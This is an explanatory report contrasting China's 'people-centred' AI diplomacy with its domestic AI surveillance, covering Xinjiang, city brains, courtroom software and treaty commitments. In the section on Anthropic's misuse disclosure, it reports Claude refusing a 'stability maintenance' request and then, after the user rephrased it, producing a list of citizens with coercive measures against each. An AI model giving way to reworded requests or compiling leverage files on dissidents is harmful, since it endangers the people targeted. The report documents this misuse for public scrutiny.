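# China's people-centred AI diplomacy and its AI surveillance at home

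## What is being compared, and why would it matter?

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that all countries should take a "people-centered approach" to artificial intelligence, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, came out on 29 September. It uses purchasing records to show that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that they are acquiring AI tools that identify people by physical traits such as their faces.

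"People-centered" is the official English for *yi ren wei ben*, a phrase that Chinese diplomats use for AI that serves human wellbeing. Whose wellbeing, and who decides, is in dispute. Critics of Beijing contrast the phrase with China's police cameras, and some conclude that Chinese promises about AI deserve little trust. This matters because China is one of the few countries that build the most capable AI systems, and an international limit on the most dangerous uses would do little without its participation. If police surveillance is good evidence that China would break its promises about AI, other governments have little reason to negotiate for them. But if that inference is wrong, refusing to negotiate gives up some protection against a danger that would cross borders.

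### Who speaks and who acts

"China" here refers to several government offices. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads the country's AI diplomacy and writes its diplomatic texts. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Ministry of Public Security, which directs the national police, handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation.

Local public security bureaus, the police departments of cities, counties and urban districts, do much of the buying. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, collected some 76,000 procurement notices and found that central planning documents make these bureaus, among other bodies, responsible for surveillance of public places. Its *State of Surveillance* includes a 2017 notice in which the police of Xiangfang district, in the north-eastern city of Harbin, described in detail the video system they hoped to buy. Kondi worked from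 a larger set, which Tatlow and Feng (2026) put at 346,298 records in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. Such records are good evidence of what officials wanted and, where a contract followed, of what they paid for, but poor evidence of whether the equipment works.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and the AI services that companies offer to the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) credited it with the strongest and most immediately influential moves in Chinese AI governance up to then. The law firm Covington's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2024) classes it as a hybrid that spans the Communist Party and the state, unlike an ordinary ministry.

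The Party has authority over all of these bodies. Covington explains that AI policy originates with the Party and the State Council, the Chinese cabinet. Party and government offices are barely separate. In a 2023 reorganisation, for example, the Ministry of Science and Technology became the office of a new Party commission on science, according to Sheehan. This arrangement is usually called the "party-state".

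This division of labour explains part of the mismatch between what China says about AI abroad and how it uses AI surveillance at home. The diplomats who draft a text on AI for humanity do not control the police officers who buy cameras in Harbin. But this is only a partial excuse, since Xi leads the Party as well as the state and gave the Shanghai speech in person.

### Xinjiang

ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that Xinjiang has the same surveillance schemes as other parts of China, but that monitoring there is far more invasive, mainly because of the people it targets. Most of the argument about Chinese surveillance therefore focuses on Xinjiang.

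The Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, in China's far north-west, covers a sixth of the country's territory, borders eight other states and has nearly 26 million people. The fullest official account from outside China is OHCHR (2022), an assessment by the UN's human rights office. Uyghurs are a Turkic people who are mostly Sunni Muslims. In 1953 they made up over three quarters of the region's population, while Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole, made up seven per cent. Uyghurs are now about 45 per cent and Han Chinese about 42 per cent, largely because Han Chinese moved west, some in response to government incentives.

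Beijing holds that Xinjiang has been Chinese since antiquity, and it blames terrorism there on a movement for a separate state called East Turkistan. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, refers to thousands of attacks between 1990 and the end of 2016. Riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, in July 2009. On 1 March 2014, eight attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, a city in China's south-west. On 22 May that year, five attackers drove two vehicles into a morning market in Urumqi and set off a bomb, killing 39. The violence was real, although the death tolls are the government's own and the white paper groups bombings, riots and peaceful separatism together.

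In May 2014 the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. It took a broad view of extremism. According to OHCHR, local authorities reportedly handed out a list of 75 signs of extremism, including a young man having a big beard and someone suddenly giving up drinking and smoking.

The campaign grew much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, a former Party secretary in Tibet, became Party chief in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026). From April 2017 officials sent large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to what the government called Vocational Education and Training Centres, which it described as schools that people could leave at any time. OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom said they had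 been detained or had worked in facilities there. None of those who had been inside a centre said they could go home, even for a visit. They described guards with guns or batons, and stays that generally lasted from two to eighteen months. A spreadsheet from one district, Karakax, which OHCHR thinks is highly likely to be authentic, lists the reasons for sending 311 people to the centres, including wearing a veil or a beard, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country.

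Nobody outside the government knows how many people the centres held. The familiar figure of one million is an extrapolation from partial data. It rests on an estimate that ten per cent of the region's ethnic minority population had been in a camp, a pre-trial detention centre or a prison, according to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, which finds the estimate plausible. The figure is often cited more narrowly; Human Rights Watch, for example, applies it only to Uyghurs in camps. OHCHR declined to confirm any total, but concluded that the centres had held "a substantial proportion" of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

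The courts also sent people to prison in the same years, on a scale that Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) describes as comparable to that of the camps. The court figures come from Chinese officials, which makes them harder to dismiss. In 2016 Xinjiang's courts gave 8,136 people sentences of more than five years, about 27 per cent of everyone they sentenced. In 2017 they gave such sentences to 86,655 people, or 87 per cent. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) took these figures from prosecutors' reports, which cover all crimes, and could not separate out the terrorism cases. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) gives a total of more than 578,000 prosecutions for 2017 to 2022, which the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, compiled from official data.

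The government says that the centres closed in 2019 and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016. Human Rights Watch accepts that some camps appear to have closed, but reports that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison. It calls the repression a crime against humanity, while OHCHR wrote only that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The government dismissed OHCHR's assessment.

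### Declarations, laws and treaties

Governments make commitments in several forms, some more binding than others. A declaration states an aim. The Chair's Statement from the Shanghai conference is one example, and a government that ignored it would face embarrassment at most.

A domestic law binds people and officials inside the country, but the state that made it can change it. Xinjiang's authorities amended their rules in October 2018 to permit the training centres, eighteen months after the large-scale referrals began. Chinese law also gives the police broad powers. Under the Counterterrorism Law of 2015, they may collect biometric data, telecommunications companies must help them with decryption, and local governments must install video systems in public areas as needed. Much of the surveillance is therefore probably lawful in China. It may still violate international rules, since, as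 OHCHR points out, a detention can comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary.

A treaty legally binds a state to other states. A state usually signs a treaty first, then formally accepts its obligations by ratifying it. China is a full party to the conventions against torture and racial discrimination. It has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on personal liberties, so it has only the weaker duty not to defeat that treaty's purpose. The clearest case of a treaty on AI is the agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. However, a treaty can be fully binding and still require its members to do little more than attend meetings.

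### Catastrophic risk and the means of trusting a promise

Other governments worry most about China's promises on catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass death or irreversible harm through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Misuse would include a small group using an AI system to design and release a lethal virus. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers its operators cannot reach. Chinese leaders now talk about this openly. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

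Credibility is how likely others should think a state is to keep a particular promise, given its interests, its record and what they can check. It describes individual promises more than whole governments. For example, a dictatorship that depends on imported oil is believable when it promises to keep a shipping lane open, but much less so when it promises to free its political prisoners.

Verification lets one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it without relying on the other's word, as when international inspectors measure a country's stock of uranium. In Xinjiang, such checks were missing. When the government announced that all the trainees had "graduated", OHCHR could neither confirm nor refute the claim, because it had no adequate official data after 2019 and no access to check on the ground.

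### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about China's AI diplomacy tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether there is a gap between what Chinese officials tell the world about AI and what Chinese police do with it. This is a factual question that texts, purchasing records and testimony can do much to answer.

The gap may be a contradiction, or the two sides may mean different things by "people". A critic reads the word as each person, including those under surveillance, while Beijing can read it as the population as a whole, whose safety, in its view, surveillance protects. This ambiguity is older than the AI diplomacy. In February 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a speech to the UN Human Rights Council titled "A People-centered Approach for Global Human Rights Progress", which OHCHR cites as an example of the official position that Xinjiang is "in essence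 about countering violent terrorism and separatism". Wang evidently saw no tension between the slogan and the policy, but whether there is one depends on what China has committed to.

A person can think the gap between China's AI diplomacy and its surveillance at home is enormous and still think it has no bearing on promises about catastrophic risk. Surveillance helps the Party keep power. The Party has no comparable interest in an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, since either would threaten it along with everyone else. A rival government can also retaliate if Beijing breaks a promise, whereas a Uyghur farmer in Karakax cannot. And if inspectors can check compliance, the agreement depends less on anyone's good character.

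Conversely, someone who accepts Beijing's whole account of Xinjiang might still have little trust in Chinese promises on catastrophic risk, because in Shanghai Xi named no limit that an outsider could test.

Secrecy is the most plausible link between the two subjects. In March 2021 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) sent China a detailed request for data on Xinjiang and got no formal response. A government with that habit may be a difficult partner in any agreement that depends on inspection, whether or not it supports the agreement's purpose. But opening data centres to inspection is different from opening prisons, and a state may show a rival what it would hide from a human rights office if the rival shows it the same in return. China's conduct in other agreements between states can help show how far the habit carries over.

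## What has China promised about people and rights in AI?

Between 2021 and 2026 China wrote, sponsored or joined at least nine international texts on AI. Only one, the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty. The other eight are declarations, proposals and recommendations, which no court or inspector can enforce.

The wording of these texts still matters, because anyone who accuses Beijing of breaking its promises has to show what it promised. Much of what China has written about AI concerns states or humanity as a whole, and far less of it concerns individuals under surveillance.

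### From UNESCO to the Action Plan, 2021 to 2025

China's oldest commitment on people and rights in AI is also the one that bears most directly on police cameras. In November 2021, China and the other member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under this text, governments and companies should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. The recommendation is not binding, so Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* overstates its force in describing it as a pledge that would have banned China's own practices. But the clause covers what a government does to people on its own territory more plainly than most of China's later texts do.

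In Geneva in November 2022, the Chinese foreign ministry submitted a non-binding position paper on the ethics of AI. Huang found its passages on human rights, privacy, basic freedoms and fair algorithms indistinguishable from what an American organisation could have written. The ministry also argued that each country should regulate AI to suit its own national conditions and that no country should obstruct another's technological development.

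China's fullest statement is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023. Its list of principles opens with "we would like to suggest the following", and most of them take the form "we should". The ministry proposes that AI should aim at "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", on condition that countries preserve "social security" (public safety) and respect humanity's "rights and interests". Other paragraphs cover privacy, discrimination, national sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI.

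The Initiative is a list of suggestions, not a legal promise, but it comes close to a political one because a government that tells all countries how they should behave can hardly claim to be exempt. Beijing also stood by the text two years later, when it submitted the Initiative again as its contribution to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025).

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, sponsored by China, on helping countries build AI capacity. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the resolution connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. It is a recommendation and mainly benefits developing countries. China also issued joint political declarations on AI, one with France in May 2024 and another in July 2025 with the leaders of the other countries in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

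Later in July 2025 the Chinese government released a thirteen-point plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. The English text, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mostly about infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries. It also calls for protecting personal privacy, eliminating discrimination and strengthening the "rights and interests" of women and children. One whole point urges everyone to implement the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN agreement, and so endorses commitments on human rights online that the plan does not spell out.

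### The speech and the treaty of July 2026

In Shanghai a year later, Xi spoke often of people and humanity but never mentioned rights or privacy. The Chinese text in People's Daily (2026) has the usual phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, in which *ren* can mean a person, people in general or humankind. The rest of the speech suggests that Xi meant humankind. He asked how humans are to "get along with thinking machines", and Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, reads the speech as a vision of humans learning to collaborate with machine intelligence. Xi was contrasting people with machines, and he did not discuss the relationship between citizens and the police.

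Xi's other main contrast was between rich and poor countries. He said China would, over five years, offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and enable 30 countries to use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These promises are easier to check than any Beijing has made about privacy or discrimination, because outsiders can count the training places and the countries using the system.

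Xi's silence on rights does not mean that China has withdrawn its earlier promises. The speech was short, and the Initiative, which Xi cited with pride, still contains the older clauses. But the emphasis has changed since 2022. Huang had already noticed a move away from the language of ethics when the Initiative came out in 2023.

The day before the speech, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the treaty that founded WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, "adheres to the people-centered principle" and promotes cooperation on AI "for the benefit of all humanity". *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV News, reports that the agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure,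 decision-making and membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

These accounts are official summaries that do not reproduce the treaty's articles. None mentions a clause on individual rights, though the treaty could still contain one. CCTV News does reassure governments considering membership that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. The treaty may therefore require members to run an organisation together without restricting their police forces.

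TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists as founders Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Brunei and Togo took part in a second signing on 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Basu wrote in May that developing countries were not backing the institutions Beijing proposed. These signatures have made that judgement out of date, but they do not prove much enthusiasm. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who wrote in the same forum as Arcesati, pointed out that China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology had not been particularly successful.

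China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He described the work of setting up the organisation as still under way, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government has since accepted the agreement too, in a decree dated 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

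| Text | Main beneficiaries | What it contains on people and rights | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Individuals and groups | No AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Recommendation |
| Position paper on AI ethics (2022) | Individuals and states | Human rights, privacy, fair algorithms; rules to suit national conditions | Statement of China's views |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Humanity and states; some clauses on groups and individuals | Wellbeing, privacy, non-discrimination, sovereignty | Proposal to other governments |
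| UN resolution on capacity-building (2024) | Developing countries | Development and sovereignty | Recommendation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Humanity and developing countries; some clauses on individuals | Access to AI, privacy, non-discrimination, sovereignty | Call on "all parties" |
| Xi's speech (2026) | Humanity and developing countries | "People-centered approach"; training and weather warnings | Political statement |
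| WAICO agreement (2026), from official summaries | Humanity and member states | "People-centered principle"; access to AI, sovereign equality | Treaty, which China has ratified |

### Conduct at home and conduct towards other states

Wellbeing, development and sovereignty are themes in almost all of China's own texts. Sovereignty protects governments from one another, but it doesn't help a resident of Urumqi who has a complaint about the city's police. In the Initiative, China asks suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It asserts that all countries, whatever their "social system", have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures, a complaint that Huang connects with American export controls on advanced chips. Sovereignty was still prominent in July 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China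 (CAC) devoted a section of a new initiative on AI agents to respect for "diverse governance models".

In the Initiative, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation, by which the drafters probably meant manipulation from abroad. The sentence is in the paragraph on sovereignty and goes on to mention interference in "other countries' internal affairs". Read on its own, the wording about manipulation and disinformation would also cover a government's propaganda to its own citizens.

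China calls for a common fight against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups", but the list does not include governments. Beijing describes policing in Xinjiang as a fight against terrorists and extremists, so an official could cite the misuse clause to support surveillance there.

China's clearest commitment about its conduct at home is on discrimination. The Initiative contains a call to "avoid biases and discrimination based on ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders", from data collection to the use of the finished product. The clause has no exception for the police or national security. The UN convention against racial discrimination also binds China, whatever technology its police use, so the Initiative's weak legal form matters less for discrimination than for other subjects, at least where ethnicity is concerned.

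Privacy has weaker protection. The foreign ministry opposes "theft, tampering, leaking, and other illegal collection and use" of personal information. This does not cover lawful collection, and the Counterterrorism Law alone allows the police a great deal of it. The promise to safeguard the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups" is limited in the same way, because this stock phrase of Chinese law normally refers to whatever the law already grants.

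The Action Plan says public bodies should be "leaders and demonstrators" in applying and governing AI. They should evaluate the security of their systems regularly and "strictly abide by data and privacy protection". Read broadly, this covers police bureaus, which are public bodies. But the services named are healthcare, education and transport, so a police chief could reasonably argue that the passage applies only to services of that kind.

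Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control, with little concern for individual liberties. The clauses on sovereignty fit this view, but those on privacy and discrimination, which Basu does not discuss, fit it less well. The Chinese texts do promise to protect individuals, but that protection depends almost entirely on the state, which writes the laws that define illegal data collection and decides whether its own police have broken them.

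### Free expression and remedies

The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech contain nothing on free expression or the public's access to information. The Initiative lists freedom last among humanity's "common values", but no clause puts it into effect. Basu predicts that language models from Chinese companies might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use them, but does not test this. If that happened, the Initiative's main safeguard would be its clause on obeying the customer country's laws, which would not help where those laws also restrict speech.

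The three texts also give no one a remedy against the state. The foreign ministry asks for "accountability mechanisms" and for clear limits on the power of "entities related to AI", but it names no court, regulator or complaints body where a person could bring a case against the police. The UNESCO Recommendation, a non-binding text that China was willing to join, covers both free expression and redress, but China left these protections out of the three texts it wrote later.

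The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a treaty with such protections. It requires governments to make remedies available to people whose human rights an AI system has violated. China has not signed it, but that shows little, because China does not belong to the Council of Europe and was not among the outside countries, such as the United States and Japan, that helped negotiate the text. Under a large exception, governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international human rights law. Beijing describes much of its surveillance in Xinjiang as protecting national security.

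## How do China's police use AI across the country?

Police across China, not only in Xinjiang, are building versions of the same system. Cameras and other sensors record people, software identifies them, and a database links each sighting to a personal file. If the person is on a watchlist, the system alerts the police, and an officer decides how to respond.

Purchasing records show little about how well any of this works, and much of the other evidence comes from the police themselves or from companies selling the technology.

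### From the camera to the officer

China built up its street cameras through two national programmes, Skynet from 2005 and Sharp Eyes from 2015. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) cites a Chinese magazine article that credited Skynet with 20 million cameras in 2017. Liyanage puts the country's total at more than 500 million security cameras.

Police also collect data from sources other than cameras. Phone trackers log the identifying signals of nearby phones, and each identity check at a hotel or railway station leaves a record. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 police handbook, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, with screenshots from a system used by the police of Hunan province. NetAskari is the pseudonym of a cybersecurity researcher who has also worked as a journalist in China. The screenshots show that police receive hotel check-ins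 in real time, including where each guest has come from. The messaging and payment apps WeChat and Alipay are another source of data, and a UN expert on freedom of assembly singled them out, according to the May issue of Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

Recognition software uses these recordings to identify people. To recognise a face, a program converts the picture into a list of numbers describing its features, then looks for the closest match among lists computed from identity photographs. Software can match voices in much the same way. Number plates are easier because the program only has to read the characters.

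Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when cameras check so many people. Suppose a city checks a million faces a day against a list of fugitives, and 100 of those fugitives walk past. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, the police would get about 1,000 false alerts and at most 100 true ones. A stricter setting would reduce the false alerts but miss more fugitives.

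A match is of little use to the police until they can connect it with other information. China's provincial police forces had kept their data in separate systems, so much of the 2018 handbook is about storage and shared formats. It proposes giving each person a single code, computed from several personal details, so that an officer can search all the records at once, even for someone without a national identity number. Such a shared pool of data is often called a police cloud. In the Hunan system, a single officer could look up a person's journeys, phone calls, social media accounts and bank records. According to NetAskari, the officer needed only a login with the right permissions, not a court order.

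The police also keep lists of "key persons" for special monitoring, including activists, former prisoners, and petitioners (people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities). An overview screen in the Hunan system showed how many ex-convicts, drug addicts and members of ethnic minorities lived in an area, so the police were tracking ethnicity in the same way as a criminal record.

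A police system in Zhangjiakou, the northern city that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics, tagged some journalists as "trackable" and could alert the police as soon as one of them entered the area. NetAskari found a demonstration version open to anyone on the internet and showed it to the German broadcaster DW. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that it contained real data, including passport photographs and phone numbers of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. The system recorded a target's train carriage and seat number, petrol use and visits to the places where petitioners gather. It also took in pictures from the face-recognition gates at local ski resorts.

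This is a form of predictive policing, the use of data to pick out people or places for police attention before an offence is known. But the software may predict very little. It alerts the police when someone on a list arrives, and the police treat the arrival as a risk.

The Zhangjiakou system is good evidence that the police could combine these kinds of data, but it was a test version, so we can infer little from it about how often they acted on them. Other bureaus have bought similar products. In 2025 the police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", according to Zheng.

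Many of China's older surveillance cameras had limited capabilities. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* explains that the network was designed to identify particular individuals, ran on outdated hardware and sent its footage to central data centres for processing. Local governments are now adding software that analyses behaviour as well as faces. Olcott (2026), in the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, found from more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts that Beijing was pushing police forces towards predictive policing. This evidence is enough to show the direction of policy, but not how many of China's cities have followed it.

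American firms including IBM, Dell and Amazon also helped to lay the foundations of China's surveillance system, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang, 2025).

### Shanghai's Pudong district

Many Chinese cities run a "city brain", a municipal platform that connects cameras, sensors and databases for city services and policing. In *The party’s AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) used Chinese documents and news reports to trace the one in Shanghai's Pudong district. They wrote the study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian and other foreign governments, according to *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025). The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study.

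The study combines procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements with tests of how Chinese AI models censor images. Its conclusions are strongly worded, and its backers are a reason to treat them with some caution. But its chapter on criminal justice relies heavily on material published by Chinese officials and state media, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge where those sources are unclear. Selection is probably a bigger problem than bias, because they concentrated on areas where AI use had changed most, or where new evidence had appeared, between 2023 and 2025. The AI use they describe may therefore be much more advanced than that of an ordinary police station.

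Pudong's city brain opened in 2018. It tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, such as emergency calls, visitors to parks and violations of waste rules. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Each township in the district has its own platform under the city brain, and neighbourhoods and villages have smaller ones.

In 2023 the township of Zhangjiang published its requirements for adding AI to its platform, and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, eventually got the job. The township's database already took in 2,300 video sources, along with readings from water monitors and door sensors. The township had used the door sensors to enforce quarantine during the Covid-19 epidemic. Baidu's software was to search the video for illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors, and to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms".

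Suppose a crowd forms outside an office building in Zhangjiang. A camera sends video to the township's platform, where software detects the gathering and raises an alarm. The platform can pass the alarm up to Pudong's city brain, which shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police as early as 2019, according to a Shanghai news outlet. An officer can then look at the picture and decide whether to send anyone.

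The people in the picture might be queuing for a shop, running from a fire or protesting about unpaid wages. The township did not specify which gatherings should set off the alarm, so the same function could prevent a crush or help the police break up a demonstration. Ryan and colleagues cite no case of the alarm in use and acknowledge that it is unclear how the automated enforcement works in practice.

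In 2019, a newspaper owned by the Shanghai Party reported that the city brain was an upgrade of a police system called the "Public Security Brain", which had more than 700,000 sensors and detectors and extended into 3,400 residential communities. The earlier system's stated purpose was to shift police work from responding to emergencies towards managing risks.

Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, announced plans for a similar system, an "AI City Brain", in September 2026. A senior official then said it was not meant for surveillance of individuals. Human Rights in China pointed out that the plan includes a police-led platform for major incidents, and that the government had not set clear limits on who could use the data.

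### What language models have added

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let the police handle text as well as pictures. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that its city brain was using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help process data. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year, according to Ryan and colleagues. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, wrote that their system could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" and help decide where to send officers.

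Announcements like these show that reported use of DeepSeek spread quickly, from a rich coastal city to a rural county. They are poor evidence of what the model does there, since a bureau that wants to look modern has an incentive to mention it. Ryan and colleagues thought in December 2025 that city brains were still at a fairly early stage in using such models.

Companies have been promising more. At a police technology conference in 2025, a director of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, said its software could analyse emergency calls and infer when a caller was describing a crime indirectly. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* also reports the company's claim that a speech model it developed recognises 74 foreign languages and 202 Chinese dialects.

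Exhibitors at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 offered tools for assessing a suspect's mental state and level of risk. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a camera from the company Tiandy that is supposed to measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once. They stand in front of it for about ten seconds, and it marks abnormal readings in yellow or red. Tiandy recommends it for areas where people wait to be interrogated.

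Tiandy claims that the results are more than 90 per cent accurate. Even if the measurements are that accurate, they are not evidence of guilt, because an innocent person waiting for a police interrogation is also likely to have a fast pulse. The company also advertises some functions that would protect detainees, such as warning of a medical emergency and flagging officers who leave a detainee unattended or conduct an interrogation alone.

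### Shanghai's 206 System

The police, prosecutors and courts also use AI in criminal cases. In 2017 the Party commission that oversees all three told Shanghai to develop software for this purpose. iFlytek built the software, usually called the 206 System after an early code name, and the city launched it in 2019. It puts data from the police, prosecutors and courts on one platform and checks whether the evidence in a case is complete. It also estimates how dangerous a suspect is, which prosecutors and judges can consider when deciding on an arrest or a suspended sentence.

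Ryan and colleagues draw on two academics who had inside access to the system and used data from 2018 to 2021. The academics found that it weighed more than 50 variables. Some, such as the severity of the alleged crime, would matter in most legal systems. Others, such as the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history, could make a poor suspect look more dangerous than a rich one accused of the same crime. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy, so defence lawyers had little to challenge.

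The 206 System predates current language models, but Shanghai's prosecutors have been adding those too. They began training models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and brought in DeepSeek in March 2025. Their software now recommends sentences and monitors prosecutors who disagree with it. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, for instance, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form for a senior official.

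China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would assist judges but never decide cases. Shanghai's procedure is compatible with that rule, since a human still signs every decision. But being more lenient than the software recommends takes more effort than following it, so a busy prosecutor will often follow it.

This is unlikely to change many verdicts, because Chinese courts already convict almost everyone who is tried. In 2024 they acquitted only 418 people, a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent. Software has more room to influence decisions on bail, detention and sentence length. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI worsens existing threats in the Chinese justice system rather than creating new ones.

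### How Chinese security staff used Claude

Outsiders rarely see what security officials ask a language model to do. One exception comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the model Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several groups of accounts that the company banned and linked to Chinese state bodies or their contractors.

One group compiled files on religious figures, most of them outside mainland China. They included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles, and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans. A single operator ran four such projects at once. Claude translated and summarised the sources, then filled in templates covering each target's scandals and other points of leverage. Anthropic believes the office produced thousands of investigations a month,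 work that previously took many teams of analysts.

Another group of users did work closer to ordinary policing. Anthropic linked one account to a city's cyber police, who used Claude to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A second user, at a police academy, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and obtained a list of ten private citizens with a measure to take against each, such as stopping a petitioner or summoning someone for a coercive talk. Anthropic does not report that anyone acted on the list. A third user, from a local state security bureau, had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and then turned the method into a manual for colleagues.

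Anthropic banned a suspected government contractor who used Claude to score news articles by political sensitivity, and another who used it to try to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

Anthropic could read the requests themselves, which is an unusual strength of its evidence, but it is less certain about who typed them. It had only medium confidence that the first contractor worked for the government and low confidence about the second. Outside researchers cannot inspect the records, and because the company chose the most notable cases, they don't show how common such use is. The disclosure fits an earlier one from OpenAI. According to Human Rights in China, OpenAI found that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

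In the religious affairs case, AI mainly saved labour. Governments have always been able to compile a file on a bishop, but a file that once took an analyst days now takes little enough work that they can compile them on much less important people.

### Does police AI reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether this spending has any political effect. They compared unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative level below the province, with what local police bought. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts for those that went to makers of facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 from police and other public security bodies.

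Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

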